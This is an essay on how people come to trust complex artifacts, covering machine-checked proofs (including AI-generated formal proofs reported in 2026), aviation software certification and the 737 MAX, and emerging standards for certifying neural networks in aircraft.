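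Lean is a language for writing such proofs and a program that checks them. The program's small core, called the kernel, accepts a line only if it is an axiom or a definition, or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. One rule allows "B" to follow from "A" and "if A, then B". Another, called induction, covers the argument for insertion sort that starts from the empty list. If someone leaves out the step about inserting a number, the kernel rejects the proof, no matter how many lists the routine has sorted correctly.

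A proof checker's kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a random search or a language model wrote the proof, and a failed attempt only wastes time. With ordinary testing, a search through many candidates can find a wrong one that passes the tests. But a sound kernel accepts only correct proofs, even if just one candidate in a trillion is correct.

People still have to trust several things, including the checker itself, which may be wrong. Sozeau and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that developers had found about one critical bug a year in the kernel of Coq, an older proof checker. A second, independently written checker reduces this risk because a false proof would have to get past both.

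A proof about a program usually concerns the text that a programmer wrote, which a compiler then translates into machine instructions. To address this, Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what the program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with random programs for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) and found more than 325 bugs. After six years of processor time, they had found none in the verified middle part of CompCert, though they found a few in parts that the proof didn't cover.

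The hardware can also be faulty. In 1994 Intel's Pentium chips turned out to give wrong answers to some divisions because a few entries were missing from a table. The proof's model may also leave out something that matters. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption that protected most Wi-Fi networks, although other researchers had proved its key exchange secure. The proof was valid, but its model did not cover how often a device installs a key, and the attack made devices install the same key again.

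What remains is the specification, which the checker takes as given.

### Can a proof nobody reads persuade anyone?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis rejected the whole approach in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof only because people read it, lecture on it, simplify it and use it in other work, which is how they find mistakes. They thought nobody would do this for a proof that a particular program is correct, because such proofs are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to a verifier and receives a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED", and saw little reason for this to increase anyone's confidence. They also expected the specifications of real programs to be as long and messy as the programs, and small changes to the code to require new proofs.

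Their account of mathematics is convincing, but the social process is less reliable than they implied. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the gap until Percy Heawood did eleven years later. Timsort's readers missed its error for about as long. Robert Pollack explained in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) that a machine can decide whether something is a proof of a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. With a proof checker, people can read and discuss the statement and the checker's kernel instead of the proof, and every later proof benefits from their work on the kernel.

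The objection that verification takes too much work has held up better. Klein and colleagues verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and reported in 2009 that about 8,700 lines of C had taken some 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. seL4 is a real program, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did not expect anyone to verify, but it is small.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a different difficulty in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by reducing it to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer took about 1,200 hours to check. No mathematician could read the whole proof. Tymoczko concluded that people accepted it partly on empirical grounds, much as a physicist accepts an instrument reading, and that accepting it changed what mathematicians meant by a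 proof.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that being able to survey a proof matters for checking it but isn't part of what makes it a proof. Mathematicians also rely on memory, paper and colleagues when they check long arguments by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-color theorem in Coq. Readers now have to trust only a general proof checker, which has also checked thousands of other proofs, instead of the special programs used in 1976.

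Tymoczko was right that some empirical trust remains, but it differs in kind from the trust that testing provides. Someone can still doubt every untested input after a million successful tests, whereas the doubt that remains after a formal proof is about the checker and the statement proved, and it doesn't grow with the number of possible inputs.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. A program on paper is a set of instructions for an abstract machine, and logic can establish what follows from them. What a real computer does when it runs the program depends on physical causes, which people can learn about only from experience. Ten computer scientists sent an angry reply to the journal that published the article, objecting that Fetzer had attacked a claim people in the field did not make.

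The British defence ministry promoted the Viper microprocessor as having a design proved correct. Avra Cohn, who did much of the proof work, warned that a proof can relate one description of a chip to another but can't verify the chip itself. A company that had licensed Viper sued the ministry in 1991 over its promises about the proof, but collapsed before the case came to court.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from assumptions that the proofs relied on, mostly where verified code met unverified code. The study found no errors in the verified protocols. Fetzer's warning therefore matters in practice, but it does not favor understanding over proof, because an engineer who has read every line of a program and knows why it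 works will also be wrong about its output if the chip divides incorrectly.

### The machine-checked proofs of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, longer than the proof De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had imagined. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about 13 million lines of code. The agents took 11 days to write it, and by November the company had cut the time to 30 hours. Experts accepted the result, although nobody could read that much code.

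Such a proof is itself an artifact, made at least partly by search, since agents try one step after another until the checker accepts the result. It is complex, nobody understands all of it, and it is verified. That refutes the stronger form of Flint's conclusion, that black-box testing is the only way to trust such an artifact. Flint could fairly reply that a formal proof is an extreme case of decomposable structure, since every line follows from a few others. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), proof checkers let people break a problem into small chunks, solve them one by one and put them back together with confidence in every piece. But the pieces don't need explanations that people can understand, since a checker can go through 13 million lines without them.

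Formal proofs have also tested the older social process. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no human had fully understood it. Quanta Magazine reports that in November the company Axiom Math announced a formal version and said it had found 96 errors in 47 published papers. Mathematicians had missed these errors, but all were minor and correctable, and the theorem was right.

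On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and they formalised the proof in Lean the next day. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which says that a set containing a line segment in every direction must have the full dimension of the surrounding space, even if its volume is zero. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the result, calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

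The checker settled whether the conclusion followed. People still had to confirm that the formal statement used the standard definitions, which is fairly easy for a conjecture that fits in a sentence or two. They also had to work out what the new method was and where else it might apply.

Another proof that OpenAI announced that day was harder to judge. It establishes that the pure quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving a theorem of this kind means proving that an object with certain properties exists. If the list of properties is too short, the proof may be valid but concern an object other than the one intended, just as a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be sorted.

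A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, received the proof from OpenAI and withheld it from publication while checking it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 3 the committee was comparing the definitions and the statement of the problem with the standard ones, and the formal version with the informal treatment. The committee soon affirmed the Lean version, while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased, according to Ben Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026).

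On November 25 Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the object was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests, a problem no proof checker could have detected. The review took five specialists several weeks, even though they did not have to recheck the logic.

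Other results show how much the size of the statement matters. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. One paper takes 199 pages to prove that a function closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers has no zeros in a certain region. A mathematician can instead check the formal statement, which is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library. Leech and colleagues therefore saw little room for rigging.

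A formal proof may also cover less than the papers that come with it. In December OpenAI released a proof that a four-dimensional space can have the overall shape of a sphere but a different smooth structure, which disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers go further, claiming among other things that there are infinitely many. Someone who hears only that the result "was checked in Lean" could easily believe that Lean had checked everything in the papers.

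These proofs can show that something is true without explaining why. The mathematicians Geoff Brumfiel interviewed for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) said they were not learning much from OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about fluid flow. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* is by a researcher whose earlier paper was the starting point for another OpenAI proof. The researcher expected that checking the calculations might take an afternoon, but that it would still be unclear why anyone would have tried this approach and what else the techniques could prove. People can verify the result without knowing these things, but they need to know them to extend it.

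### Saying what to prove

A formal statement can go wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that type has no negative numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A reader who doesn't know these conventions may misread a formula. A theorem can also be empty. If it begins "for every list that is both longer and shorter than ten", it is true whatever its conclusion, because no such list exists.

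People can guard against such mistakes by using definitions that many others have relied on, and by proving simple consequences that ought to hold. If a definition of "in order" doesn't allow a proof that 1, 2, 3 is in order, the definition is wrong. The Yang–Mills committee's stronger tests served a similar purpose. These checks require people who know the subject well, but those people don't need to understand the proof.

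Superoptimizers use the original program as the specification, so nobody has to write a new one. The search may produce a strange program, but it has to behave exactly as the original did, including any mistakes. A faster version of Timsort proved equivalent to the faulty one would have crashed on the same lists.

Many tasks have neither an old program to compare the new one against nor a formal statement of what it should do. John Wentworth imagined an AI that gives a shopper a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for them. The shopper could have every step checked and still not know whether its assumptions about what they value are right. He also considered a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. Specifying formally what the code should do can take as much work as writing it, and many customers don't know precisely what they want.

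Another commenter objected that this has little to do with how hard it is to check solutions. Some mathematical problems would take an impractical amount of computing power to solve, but anyone can describe a slow procedure that would solve them, whereas nobody can describe any procedure that would identify the best fridge. The objection is correct, and it explains why better proof checkers won't help with the fridge or with the network that labels dogs and cats.

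People can still prove narrower things about such systems, for example that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, or that a controller never sends a motor more than a set voltage. These guarantees hold for every input, but someone has to think to ask for them. Most buyers of single-hose air conditioners wouldn't have thought to ask for a proof about the air coming in under the door. The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so mathematicians can't simply supply answers without explanations.

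## What must be understood before an aircraft is certified?

Flint's *Search versus design* uses aircraft certification as one of its two examples of trust in practice. According to the paper, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft, it relies on both flight tests and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works. This is broadly right, but FAA staff read only part of that description themselves, and they accept some features mainly because those features passed a test.

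The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on showing that an airliner's equipment is safe, distinguishes between simple and complex systems much as Flint does. If a system has few functions and few links to other systems, inspection and exhaustive testing may be enough to find its mistakes. The FAA defines a system as complex if its operation or its ways of failing are hard to comprehend without analytical methods. Engineers may be unable to list all the states such a system can be in, or there may be too many to test. For these systems the FAA accepts *development assurance*, planned work throughout development to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product.

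Manufacturers usually follow three industry standards. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety. RTCA, a US standards body, publishes DO-178C, on software. A manufacturer may use another method if the regulator accepts it.

### From hazards down to code

The work begins with a *functional hazard assessment*. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, such as stop on a runway, and ask what would happen if each function were lost or malfunctioned. At the level of the whole aircraft, the answers don't depend on how the aircraft performs the function. Losing all braking on a short runway is equally dangerous with hydraulic or electric brakes. At this stage engineers need to understand the aircraft's purpose and operating conditions, but not yet how its parts work.

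They then grade each failure by severity. The grade determines how often the failure may happen and the *design assurance level* of the equipment involved, from A to E, which sets how much evidence the manufacturer has to produce. The table combines the FAA's permitted rates with the number of DO-178C objectives at each level, as listed by Rapita Systems, which sells tools for checking software. An objective is something the manufacturer has to establish, for example that the tests cover every requirement.

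| Severity | Possible effect | Permitted average rate per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
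| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The rates apply to failures such as a seized pump or a broken sensor. The FAA does not count a programming mistake as a failure, though it may cause one, and nobody could run software for the billions of hours needed to measure how often its mistakes cause failures. The FAA therefore requires more checking of the software when the hazard is more severe, but not a measured failure rate. Nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives makes a program fail less than once in a billion hours.

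A second rule is that no single failure may be catastrophic, so engineers normally reach the one-in-a-billion target by designing the aircraft so that a catastrophe would take two or more failures at once. If the main system fails once in a million flight hours and its backup has a hidden fault a thousandth of the time, the two coincide about once in a billion hours, but only if they are independent. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Testing can't show this, so engineers have to know the aircraft's structure, including whether two pumps share a power supply and whether two cables run through a bay where one burst pipe could cut both.

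As Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* explains, engineers begin the safety assessment by assessing hazards for the aircraft and then for each system, and they check whether the proposed design could meet its targets. Once the parts exist, they work upwards from them to verify that the targets have been met. They look for common causes of failure throughout. According to LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing*, ARP4754B passes the assurance levels down to the subsystems and their hardware and software.

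*Function Extraction*, by Bartholomew, Burns and colleagues, describes how developers split up software requirements under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. They turn the system's requirements into high-level requirements for the software, divide these among the parts of the program, and break them into lower-level requirements until a programmer can write code for each. Every line of code has to trace back to a low-level requirement, and every requirement has to lead to code and to tests. Developers can follow this two-way record, called *traceability*, forwards to find unmet requirements and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. A trained neural network has no lines written to meet particular requirements, so it can't satisfy this rule as it stands.

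The code also has to meet limits on complexity, such as how much its parts depend on one another and how deeply conditions nest. This is the tidying that Flint calls factorization, but in aviation software the developer has to show a reviewer that they have done it.

### What the tests have to reach

Tests provide much of the evidence that the software meets its requirements. Developers test small pieces of software, then the pieces together, and then the software on its hardware, before anyone tests the aircraft. Testers write the tests from the requirements, so they can work out the correct result without looking at the code.

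*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that tests written from requirements alone can miss a good deal. One of its examples is a requirement to detect a red traffic light. A programmer might check whether the red lamp is on, or check that the green and yellow lamps are both off. The two versions agree while exactly one lamp is lit, but if the signal loses power, the second version reports a red light. A tester who saw only the requirement might not think of that case.

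Developers therefore also measure *structural coverage*, or how much of the code the tests run. The demands rise with the assurance level. At level D, the tests only have to cover the high-level requirements, so the software can remain close to a black box. From level C up, they also have to cover the low-level requirements and run every statement in the program. At level B and above, they must also make every decision come out both true and false.

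Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning should sound if an aircraft is low (A) and its wheels are up (B), or if the crew press a test button (C). The decision is "(A and B) or C", and four tests are enough to meet the requirement.

| Test | A: low | B: wheels up | C: button pressed | Warning sounds |
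|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | true |
| FTF | false | true | false | false |
| TFF | true | false | false | false |
| TFT | true | false | true | true |

TTF and FTF differ only in A but have different outcomes, so A must have caused the change. TTF and TFF isolate B in the same way, and TFF and TFT isolate C. If the programmer had written "or" instead of "and", the warning would sound in FTF even though the aircraft is high, and the test would fail.

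A decision with *n* separate conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 such tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of level A software from five pieces of airborne equipment. More than 80% of some 20,000 logical expressions had only one condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. At 100 tests per second, testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while the 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than half a second.

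Using only four tests can leave a mistake undetected. Suppose a programmer wrongly wrote "(A and B) exclusive-or C", where "exclusive or" is true only when exactly one side is true. All four tests would still pass and the coverage would still be complete, but the warning would not sound if the crew pressed the button while the aircraft was low with its wheels up. MC/DC shows that each condition affects the decision, but it doesn't show that the decision is right for every combination of conditions.

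Measuring coverage can still expose errors when every test passes. In another example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is "A and (B exclusive-or C)", but the programmer has typed B where A should be. The program gives the right answer on all four tests, which reviewers had accepted as adequate. These tests would fully cover the correct program, but not this one. Whenever B is false, the faulty program returns false whatever the result of the exclusive-or, so two of the tests reveal nothing about that operation. To fill the gap in coverage, an engineer has to go back to the requirement, and should then notice that A is missing from the program.

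Tests may miss some code because they are incomplete or because somebody forgot to write down a requirement. The code may also be *deactivated*, deliberately left unused in this version, perhaps because it serves an optional feature. Or it may be *dead* code, which serves no requirement and was left in by mistake. The main worry is that the program can do something nobody intended.

The standard counts only coverage from tests of the requirements, because tests written from the code can miss its errors. If a developer closed the coverage gap by reading the unexercised code and writing a test to run it, the test's expected result would be whatever the code already does. For example, if a forgotten line silences the low-altitude warning above a certain speed, the test would confirm that the warning falls silent above that speed. Tests written from the code also can't reveal a requirement that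 nobody implemented, since it has no code to test.

A tool can measure coverage, but explaining a gap requires someone who knows what the code is for. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative called Overarching Properties, which replaces the long list of objectives with three properties. The developers must have captured the intent accurately, the system must be correct with respect to that intent, and anything that doesn't trace back to the intent must be harmless. This gives manufacturers more freedom in how they work, but they still have to account for anything in the system that wasn't intended.

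### Parts that mainly have to pass a test

Some evidence comes from testing what theory can't fully predict. US rules require that an airliner can complete its flight after hitting a four-pound bird at cruising speed. Manufacturers fire dead birds at aircraft parts from compressed-air guns, because calculation alone can't reliably predict how the bird and the structure will deform. To test for metal fatigue, they put an airframe in a rig that bends it through thousands of simulated flights. They still assume that cracks will form, and schedule inspections to find them before they become dangerous.

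These tests are acceptable because engineers know enough physics to choose hard cases. A part that survives a strike by a heavy, fast bird will normally survive a lighter or slower one in the same place, and a test rig can simulate more flights on an airframe than any aircraft will make. Cracks also usually grow slowly enough for mechanics to catch them. Software, however, can pass a hard test and fail an easier one, and its faults don't grow gradually as cracks do.

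Even so, the test covers only the cause of failure that it simulates. Most structural parts in aircraft systems can break for reasons other than fatigue, so the FAA does not let manufacturers assume that these parts will never break just because they meet the fatigue requirements.

The FAA also makes exceptions where it can't define the conditions well enough to calculate a failure rate. Because evacuations differ so much, it instead asks for particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for some emergency equipment. For example, an escape slide has to deploy and inflate five times in a row without failing. Five passes alone would show with 95% confidence only that a slide fails less than about 45% of the time. Most of the confidence that a slide will work must come from knowing how slides work and from experience with earlier ones.

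### How much the regulator reads

FAA reviewers usually examine an airliner's software at a few stages, from the plans to the finished product, and follow a sample of requirements through to the code and the test results. They don't read every line. The procedure Hayhurst and colleagues suggest for assessing a claim of MC/DC is mostly a review of plans, tools, test cases and the developer's own checklists. If these are in order, the reviewer infers that the unexamined parts probably are too.

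The manufacturer's staff make many of the certification decisions. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a company's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf, and most aviation authorities delegate in some way. *Trust and technology*, a sociological study of FAA certification, argues that regulators can't avoid delegating, because their staff lack the practical knowledge of people who work on the technology every day and so end up judging whether those people deserve trust.

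Manufacturers, too, often know little about the internal designs of the many components they buy from subcontractors, as Rushby points out in *Scientific Certification*. Certifiers therefore have to approve systems "without looking inside subsystems", using evidence delivered with the components. This counts against a literal reading of Flint's claim, since whoever approves the aircraft need not understand each subsystem. But somebody at the supplier has to understand it well enough to produce the evidence, and the engineers who join the components rely on an accurate account of what each one does, which in Flint's terms is a story that others have checked.

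### The Boeing 737 MAX

This arrangement depends on the quality of the descriptions that people pass on. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

A software function called MCAS was part of the cause. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s despite the size and position of its new engines. When the nose rose too far relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. On both flights, a faulty reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up.

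Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and limited it to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. It later extended MCAS to slower flight, where the stabiliser has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected for it.

The hazard assessment had graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The rule against catastrophic single failures therefore didn't prohibit a design that depended on one sensor. The grade relied on assumptions about the crew, including that pilots would immediately relieve heavy forces on the controls. Boeing had simulated an unwanted activation, but not the faulty sensor or the alarms it would set off.

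An international team with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed the approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS grew from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one, but Boeing did not consistently update the hazard and safety assessments. Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted, which were so extensive and fragmented that the team found it hard to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance.

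The FAA had delegated a high share of the approvals to Boeing and knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether the planned checks were adequate. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board responsible for training requirements did not fully understand the system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered delegation compatible with safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved.

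The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is harsher. It blames Boeing for faulty technical assumptions and a lack of openness, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". It also finds that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international team had already reached similar conclusions about Boeing's assumptions and the FAA's oversight.

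Boeing and the FAA maintained that the approval complied with regulations. The House committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate, and the international team warned that meeting every rule doesn't guarantee safety. Tracing each line of code to a requirement would not have prevented the crashes, because the nose-down commands followed from the design. The more basic mistake was one of validation, in deciding what the aircraft had to withstand.

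The MAX can support either side of the argument about understanding. A critic of Flint could say that an inaccurate description gave people false confidence, and that a simulator test with a failed sensor and an ordinary crew might have exposed the danger without any theory. But to choose that test, somebody would have had to know that MCAS depended on one sensor and could act repeatedly, and to ask what the pilots would experience if the sensor failed. The description was more accurate when MCAS was weaker, and it became misleading because the design changed and the safety documents weren't updated to match.

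A long description can also hide a simple danger. Shankar and colleagues describe the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all fourteen people on board. Leaking fuel caught fire on a hot air duct close to a fuel tank. The manufacturer's formal safety argument had distracted from the basic rule of keeping fuel away from ignition sources. Shankar and colleagues conclude that a good safety argument should make its flaws easy to find, and that engineers should avoid designs for which nobody can give such an argument.

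In response to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a 2020 US law called for clearer documentation of technical details, failures and the time pilots need to respond, and the FAA revised its guidance accordingly. DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B* notes that the new version of the aircraft development standard puts more emphasis on finding unintended behaviour and adds a method for analysing how effects spread from one system to another.

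Aviation's safety record is some evidence that the approach works. In the five years before the international review, airliners averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. But trained pilots, regular maintenance and lessons from earlier accidents also contributed to this record, and no regulator has approved a comparable fleet on tests alone, so the record can't show how much of the safety comes from understanding the parts.

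The clearer support for Flint comes from the reasoning engineers have to do. They can't observe a one-in-a-billion coincidence in a test, so they have to know which parts could fail together. They can't tell whether code the tests never ran is harmless until somebody finds out why it's there. No one person needs to know all this. A supplier can understand a pump, a programmer one module and a safety engineer the connections between them, as long as each passes on an accurate account. With MCAS, people understood many of the pieces, but the account of what the pieces did together was out of date.

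## How can a neural network be approved for use in an aircraft?

A developer of conventional aviation software must be able to say which requirement each line of code serves. Nobody can do this for the weights in a trained neural network. In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, which writes aviation standards in Europe, set up a joint committee of companies, regulators and universities to deal with the problem. The committee first identified where existing standards fail for machine learning, and in 2021 it published these gaps in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a "statement of concerns".

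SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later presentation by the committee, summarizes the gap in three points. Engineers normally start from knowledge, which they write down as requirements and models, but a network is developed from data. The existing standards are for software made "by humans for humans", which other people can read and audit, but nobody can directly understand the design of a complex network. Programmers can trace source code to the functions it serves, but training produces a detailed design without such links.

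Structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, doesn't help either. The program that runs a network is short. For each artificial neuron, it multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. It does this whatever the input, so one test runs every line. That test will normally also cover both outcomes of the check for a negative total, because some neurons have negative totals and others don't. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage.

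A network with random weights would also score 100% on code coverage, because the same lines run whatever the weights are. A gap in coverage can expose an unintended function in hand-written code, but any unintended behaviour in a network comes from the weights. Engineers can still use the usual methods to verify the short program that runs the network, but this only shows that it does the arithmetic correctly.

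Regulators and manufacturers have therefore looked for other evidence, such as information about the data and training, and measurements of the finished network. They also limit the harm a network can do if its output is wrong.

### Checking the data and the training

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses an approach it calls *learning assurance*, in which developers do planned, systematic work to show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The network also has to meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new inputs and small disturbances.

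Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA and the joint committee add another V for the network, making a W. In the added V, developers collect data, train the network and verify it. They then install it on the aircraft's computer and check that it still behaves the same.

Traceability is still required, but in a different form. Developers have to document the whole path from the raw data to the installed network, so that an auditor can establish which data and training run produced a given version. If a network misjudges snowy runways, this record may show that the training data contained hardly any snow. But it doesn't explain what the network's weights do.

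Developers also still have to show coverage, but of the network's inputs instead of its code. They define an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the network is supposed to work, and must show that their test data cover all of it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tries this on a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It divides the height difference between the aircraft into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until they are closest into 60. That makes over 6 million combinations, not counting the system's previous advice.

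Some of these combinations are harmless. If neither aircraft climbs or descends faster than 3,200 feet per minute, they can close a height difference by at most about 530 feet in five seconds, so two aircraft 1,500 feet apart in height cannot collide in that time. The team cut the space by about 60% by removing cases that physics rules out or makes safe. A combination counts as covered once one test falls inside it. The network could still be wrong elsewhere in that combination, and Stefani and colleagues call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour but not a guarantee of it.

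The installed network needs its own check because the aircraft's computer may store numbers less precisely than the computer used for training. Adding the same numbers in a different order can also change the rounding. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows how developers can apply test results from the training computer to the aircraft's computer. Suppose the network is allowed an error of at most 10 feet, and the trained version was never wrong by more than 7 feet on the test data. If the installed version never differs from the trained one by more than 3 feet on those data, its error there is at most 7 + 3 = 10 feet. Developers can do this without understanding the network, but the result covers only the inputs they tested.

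### Measuring the finished network

The US Federal Aviation Administration has a different emphasis. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the joint committee's draft standard concentrates on how developers make a network and pays too little attention to the network that will actually fly. It has described six characteristics that developers should turn into requirements and then support with evidence:

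- **Precision** is how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
- **Behaviour** covers what the network does inside its operational design domain, and also what it does outside it.
- **Expected error** is a statistical measure of how wrong the network will be in use.
- **Level of confidence** is a statistical assessment of how good a calculated output is.
- **Sensitivity** is how much the output changes when the input changes.
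- **Data completeness** means that the data cover all the valid inputs.

For example, a network that locates the centre line of a runway might have to be accurate to within half a metre, and its estimate might have to stay steady when the picture gets slightly darker. Engineers can measure all of this without knowing what any neuron does. But these measurements have the usual limits of testing, because the expected error can be tiny even if a rare input produces a dangerous output.

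The sorting networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained give some support to the American view, since a record of the training would not have shown which procedure each one had learned. But measurements on random lists didn't show this either. To find out, someone had to test the networks on unusual lists or examine their internal workings.

The FAA also distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. It plans to approve only learned systems at first.

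### Limiting the harm

Engineers can also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the aircraft to handle its errors. A report for the FAA, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), examines two ways to do this. In *run-time assurance*, a monitor checks the system during flight and switches to a simpler backup if the aircraft is about to leave safe limits. *Contingency management* means planning what the aircraft should do when something goes wrong.

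People can write the monitor and the backup by hand and verify them under the existing rules. Flint's critics had this arrangement in mind when they said engineers should avoid depending on one component to be perfect. However, a monitor can catch only problems that its designers programmed it to check for and that its sensors can detect. It can easily reject a command to turn too sharply, but if a network mistakes the edge of a runway for the centre line, its commands may look normal.

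Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, explore how far this approach could go. Their hypothetical system uses cameras on the nose and both wings to keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. They assume design assurance level A, the level for systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and use Overarching Properties, the alternative to DO-178C's long list of objectives.

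Paul and colleagues assess failures separately for the whole system, for each camera's subsystem and for the network inside it. They then require the surrounding parts, including the flight management system that receives the network's estimates, to handle unpredictable outputs. They conclude that the approach is promising but needs more work, and their report is not FAA policy. Three cameras help most if their networks don't all fail under the same conditions, such as low sun on a wet runway. Showing that the networks fail independently is as hard as showing it for programs written by different teams.

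### A collision-avoidance table and 45 networks

The best-studied aviation networks belong to ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Before using a network, its designers described mathematically how encounters between aircraft unfold and set penalties for collisions and needless alerts. A computer then scored each possible piece of advice in each situation and stored the scores in a large table.

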